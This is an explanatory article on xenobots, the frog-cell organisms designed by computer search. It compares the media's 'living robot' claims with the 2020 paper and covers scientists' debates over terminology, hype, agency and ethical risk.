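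A drug test gave indirect evidence that the neurons affected movement. PTZ, which causes seizures in animals, made the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots simpler but made the paths of most neurobots more complex. The neurons might have caused this difference by sending signals or by changing the number of ciliated cells on the surface, since bodies with denser nerve growth had fewer ciliated cells. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not reliably take more complex paths.

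## The "living robots" coverage and the dispute over what xenobots are

The University of Vermont announced the paper under the headline "Team builds first living robots." In the paper, Kriegman and colleagues used the terms "reconfigurable organisms" and "living machines," and reserved "biobots" for possible medical versions. Levin, one of the researchers, also referred to "these living robots" in the announcement.

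Coverage spread within the week. KVIA, a Texas television station, ran CNN's *Meet the xenobot*, which introduced the "world's first living, self-healing robots." The Conversation published a commentary on the "world's first 'living robots'." Live Science used "living machine" in a report that Scientific American also ran, as *World’s First “Living Machine” Created Using Frog Cells and Artificial Intelligence*. Yasinski's *Algorithm Designs Robots Using Frog Cells*, in The Scientist, more carefully described a structure that was not quite an organism and not quite a machine. Tufts University's *Scalable Pipeline for Designing Reconfigurable Organisms* also lists coverage in the Boston Globe, the New York Post and Forbes.

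Much of this coverage repeated the university's text. CNN, Live Science and The Conversation all used the same quotation from Bongard, that xenobots are neither a traditional robot nor a known species of animal. But Live Science gave the size of a xenobot as several hundred cells and The Conversation as 500 to 1,000, although a finished one has about 5,000. The university's phrase "a few hundred simulated cells," which referred to voxels, may explain at least one of the low figures.

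### The claims and the paper

The university's announcement said that xenobots "can move toward a target," but no experiment in the paper tested this. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded distance traveled in any direction, and the team then checked whether the living copies moved forward. The Conversation went further, reporting that xenobots can be "programmed" to target certain objects, which they then "unwittingly seek." The closest result in the paper is a set of bodies that pushed a block, only in simulation.

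The university was more careful about whether xenobots could carry things. It said they could "perhaps" pick up a payload, and explained further down the page that the pouch for holding objects had worked only in simulation. Other writers left out this distinction. *Living robots*, an article by Coghlan and Leins on a bioethics site, lists holding objects in a pouch among the things xenobots can do. Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022) describes a donut-shaped xenobot that collected particles in its hole in a petri dish, a result the 2020 paper does not report.

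The most ambitious claims concerned future uses. In the announcement, Levin said one could imagine xenobots gathering microplastic in the oceans or scraping plaque out of arteries. The paper attached conditions to such ideas. Xenobots might seek out toxic waste if someone first equipped them with sensors, enzymes and signaling circuits, and versions made from a patient's own cells could clear arteries. CNN left out the conditions and called the uses "immediate practical tasks."

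The xenobots were not ready for use in the bloodstream or the ocean. The walking ones crept across the floor of a still dish, which is very different from moving through flowing blood. They lived in a weak salt solution, and seawater is several times saltier. *Meet the Xenobots, Virtual Creatures Brought to Life* (Sokol, 2020), a New York Times article reported from the Tufts laboratory, said that none of the researchers wanted to predict when any application might arrive.

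The paper also won several honors, which Kriegman and colleagues list on their project page. It received the National Academy of Sciences' Cozzarelli Prize in Engineering and Applied Sciences, and the International Society for Artificial Life named it outstanding paper of the year. London's Design Museum included the xenobots in its Beazley Designs of the Year. The paper made the Altmetric Top 100, which ranks research by online attention, so its inclusion partly reflects the news coverage.

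### Were they just animal caps?

According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, the most common complaint on social media was that xenobots were nothing new. Some developmental biologists saw "xenobot" as just a new name for the animal cap, which they had studied for decades.

In an essay with colleagues, Blackiston accepts much of the complaint that xenobots are animal caps under a new name. The simplest xenobots in the later studies are spherical animal caps, and he thinks an unmodified cap should keep its old name. He avoids the word "xenobot" himself. But he thinks the complaint doesn't cover the whole program, which also produced carved bodies and bodies with several tissues in chosen places.

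His reply is convincing for the 2020 walking experiment. Unlike an ordinary animal cap, those bodies contained heart muscle, had their cilia suppressed and took their shape from a computer search. The complaint is much stronger against the plain ciliated spheres that came later.

Levin bases some of his broadest claims on the spheres. He defines a xenobot as a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default once the rest of the embryo no longer influences them, and he writes that in xenobots "nothing was added." That describes the spheres well but not the walking bodies, which had heart muscle added.

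### Were they robots?

Other biologists objected to the word "robot." Evans reports in *But then people argue, what's life?* that Kriegman came to their 2021 interview straight from a Twitter argument about the word. He told her that a xenobot is a robot because it does useful work, or at least "the rudiments of useful work." Blackiston instead pointed to his method. Like a roboticist, he puts together sensors, actuators and scaffolds, but he uses cells for them.

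In the essay, Kriegman writes that parts of animals are not robots, but that they become artifacts once someone combines and shapes them to produce a desired behavior. Pioneer Works remarked that this would make Frankenstein a robot. In his interview with Nautilus, Bongard cited the origin of the word "robot" in *Rossum's Universal Robots*, a play written about a century ago in which the robots are made of biological material rather than metal. This origin shows that a robot need not be metal, but it does not show that xenobots are robots.

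Blackiston's position changed between the two versions of the essay. In the 2022 preprint, written with colleagues, he preferred the term "biological robots" and saw no difference between a robot with a synthetic scaffold and one with a living scaffold. He defined a robot by its design and function, not its material. In the published 2023 version, he sees "little difference" between the two and prefers the term "biomachine." He adds that the term will shift toward "biobot proper" as the designs become able to sense and respond to their surroundings. He still rejects the objection about material, but he now treats sensing as a requirement before the name fully applies.

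He doesn't consider them organisms either, despite the title of the 2020 paper. Coghlan and Leins similarly think xenobots are arguably "life-forms" but lack the integrated self-maintenance of an organism. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler later suggested a simpler distinction in The Niche's *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids*. Researchers make organoids to reproduce parts of real organs and biobots to do jobs, so the difference may be mostly in what the researchers intend. On that view, the same ball of cells could be either, and a reader can learn little from the name about what it can do.

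### The charge of hype

Knoepfler questioned the early claims in *Xenobots*, a 2021 post on his blog, The Niche. He hadn't seen the xenobots walk in the videos, doubted that they worked together in groups, and thought the cut halves were sticking back together rather than healing. He also objected to a claim CNN had attributed to the study, that xenobots were safer than ordinary machines. The study calls the organisms nontoxic but reports no test of their safety in people or the environment.

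Some of his criticism was overstated. The muscle-driven bodies did crawl, and xenobots last for days or weeks, not "some hours" as he wrote. But his view of healing was close to that of coauthor Kriegman, who writes that the way xenobots close their wounds is consistent with a model of sticky particles that adhere blindly. Knoepfler thought the work was "very cool" and the matter still unsettled.

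The dispute resumed over the 2021 self-replication study. The Wyss Institute announced that xenobots could build copies of themselves "again and again," although the process had never lasted beyond four generations. John Timmer, science editor of Ars Technica, found the research "generally interesting" but objected that the offspring were not true copies. His more modest description, quoted by Pioneer Works, was that moving clusters of cells organize other cells into smaller clusters. Timmer partly blamed the headlines on the team's loose use of terms. Pioneer Works thought he was scapegoating one project for a kind of publicity that researchers increasingly need to win funding.

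In the 2022 preprint, Kriegman wrote that the team had offered visions of xenobots that clean up the environment and fight cancer because a compelling purpose helps with reporters and funders. He conceded that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" and may never become a viable technology. This fits poorly with his earlier definition of a robot as something that does useful work, unless the "rudiments" are enough.

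Blackiston says he removed his name from several articles that misrepresented the findings, after some publishers refused to address his concerns. He also sees a conflict of interest in scientists promoting their own results, because they are "both producing and selling the product." Two of his coauthors, Levin and Bongard, also have a commercial interest. They disclose in the essay that they cofounded Fauna, a company that works on AI-designed biological robots.

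### Do xenobots have agency?

An agent, in the sense at issue here, uses information about its situation to act toward some end. Kriegman called a xenobot an "autonomous agent" in his 2020 interview with Live Science, but in the same sentence he compared it to a wind-up toy. He meant that nobody steers it from outside.

In the later essay, Kriegman argues that nothing inside a xenobot steers it either. Individual cells sense their surroundings and communicate with their neighbors, but no known mechanism lets the whole body use this information to guide its movement. The xenobot runs under open-loop control. It sometimes seems to "decide" to turn around, or to return to an object as if to examine it. Kriegman points out that a bundle of motors with no sensors can do the same when it tips into a new resting position and starts pushing in another direction.

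Blackiston agrees, writing that the muscle and cilia behave like wind-up toys, predictably enough for the team to model them. He adds that several periodicals have credited xenobots with some degree of cognition, which the data do not support. After an interview with Pioneer Works, he emailed the writer to ask them not to use "cognitive terms" such as "think," "goal" or "intelligence."

Levin instead starts from the cells, calling living tissue an "agential material." He means that its parts have preferred states and some capacity to make decisions, so an engineer does better to influence their behavior than to place every piece. In a Scientific American video, he describes this as collaborating with the material. His laboratory's "Picasso tadpoles" illustrate the idea. The researchers scrambled the facial features of embryonic tadpoles, and by the time the animals became frogs, their eyes,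 noses and mouths had moved to the right places.

The 2020 xenobots are a weaker example. Their heart cells synchronized and their wounds closed without instruction, but Blackiston layered and carved the tissue, which was closer to placing every piece than to steering. Levin also acknowledges that his group has not yet claimed any particular degree of agency for whole xenobots. He and Kriegman therefore disagree less than it seems from the words they use, since Kriegman accepts that the cells are active and Levin has not shown that the body is guided.

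Bongard objects to the question itself. He thinks scientists divide bodies from brains, and machines from their instructions, because that makes them easier to understand. A self-replicating xenobot has no separate instructions for collecting cells. Its shape determines how it moves and therefore what it collects, or as he puts it, "the shape is the tape." The walking bodies support part of this view, because their shape turned irregular contractions into forward movement in the simulation. A shape can do that without any information from outside, so Bongard's view is compatible with Kriegman's open-loop account.

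An experiment could test whether xenobots use what they sense to guide their movement. Researchers could put a chemical that harms the cells on one side of a dish, film many xenobots, and compare them with simulated bodies that have the same shapes and motors but no sensors. If the xenobots avoided the chemical more often than the simulated bodies did, researchers could then block the receptor that detects it. If the xenobots stopped avoiding the chemical but still moved as well as before, that would be evidence against Kriegman's account. A mere reaction, such as stopping after an electrical pulse, would not be enough to challenge it.

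To test Levin's view, researchers would instead have to see whether cells return to a particular form after different kinds of damage, and whether they do so by routes that a model of sticky particles would not predict. Bongard's view is the hardest to test because it is largely about which categories are useful.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) proposes general measurements for such disputes and uses xenobots as a test case. It distinguishes a system that maintains itself from one that also favors states in which it can survive. It counts a system as an agent only if the system also uses an internal state, which it produces itself, to adjust how it interacts with its environment before a future condition arrives.

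They would look for this in two steps. First, they would check whether measuring some internal signal improves a model that uses a xenobot's surroundings and immediate reactions to predict whether it will stay healthy. For example, the measurement might reduce the model's average error from 0.40 to 0.30. They would then disrupt the signal and check whether the xenobot gets worse at protecting itself than one with similar damage elsewhere. Both results are necessary because a signal that only predicts health might be a by-product, and one that only affects behavior might be part of an ordinary feedback loop, like a thermostat's.

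Another of their measures is the share of a system's links between sensing and action that it builds for itself, weighted by how much each link matters to its survival. This share can't be calculated for the 2020 xenobots at the level of the whole body, because nobody has identified a link between sensing and action at that level.

López-Díaz and Gershenson call xenobots "stress tests" for the theory rather than decisive evidence, and they report no xenobot measurements of their own. They suggest that a xenobot may count as goal-directed if it keeps a stable form or behavior when disturbed. The 2020 results are mixed on this test, since the bodies closed their wounds but the paper describes no attempt by the inverted ones to turn back over.

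### The claim about unintended consequences

In the university's announcement, Levin also said that people are right to fear complex systems they don't understand, and claimed that the study was "a direct contribution" to dealing with the unintended consequences of such systems. His examples ranged from self-driving cars to gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population. He argued that science has concentrated on low-level rules and also needs to learn how to predict and control what large numbers of parts do together.

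The pipeline gives this some support. The team modeled no genes, yet correctly predicted which way a body of several thousand cells would move and that it would move less well upside down.

The simulation's failures are at least as informative as its successes. The team discovered only through comparison with real organisms that its first designs, which leaped, could not work. The simulation also did not predict that the heart cells would coordinate their beats. This coordination happened to help, so the organisms passed the test of direction even though the simulation was wrong about how their muscle worked. A check on the intended behavior can easily miss this kind of error, which might do harm in another system.

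The study therefore supports the narrower claim that repeated comparison with reality can correct a simulation when trials are easy to run and failures are harmless, as they were in a petri dish. Nobody can safely learn how a gene drive behaves by releasing it. Levin himself writes that the genome and current models are not enough to predict what such cells can do. He invites readers to register predictions of what else the cells can do before anyone runs the experiments. Checking those predictions would test his claim better than the 2020 study did.

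### Moral status and risk

Few people argue that the 2020 xenobots could suffer, since they had no nervous system. Coghlan and Leins were concerned about later versions that might have one and become sentient. The neurobots of 2026 do have active neurons, though nothing in the experiments shows that they feel anything. Levin thinks moral concern should depend on properties such as agency and intelligence rather than on what something is made of or where it came from. By that standard, the dispute over open-loop control also matters ethically.

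People have raised concerns about xenobots being used as weapons, released into the environment or put in the body. The machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson asked in Sokol's article how anyone would assess and regulate the toxicity, lifespan and possible reproduction of xenobots. Levin replied that worrying about xenobots in a world full of natural and engineered pathogens was "just nuts." CNN had reassured its readers that xenobots could not reproduce, but less than two years later the team showed that they could. Blackiston told Nautilus that replication depends on researchers supplying loose frog stem cells and would never happen in a pond. Kriegman considers the carbon footprint of the simulations arguably the most pressing ethical concern.
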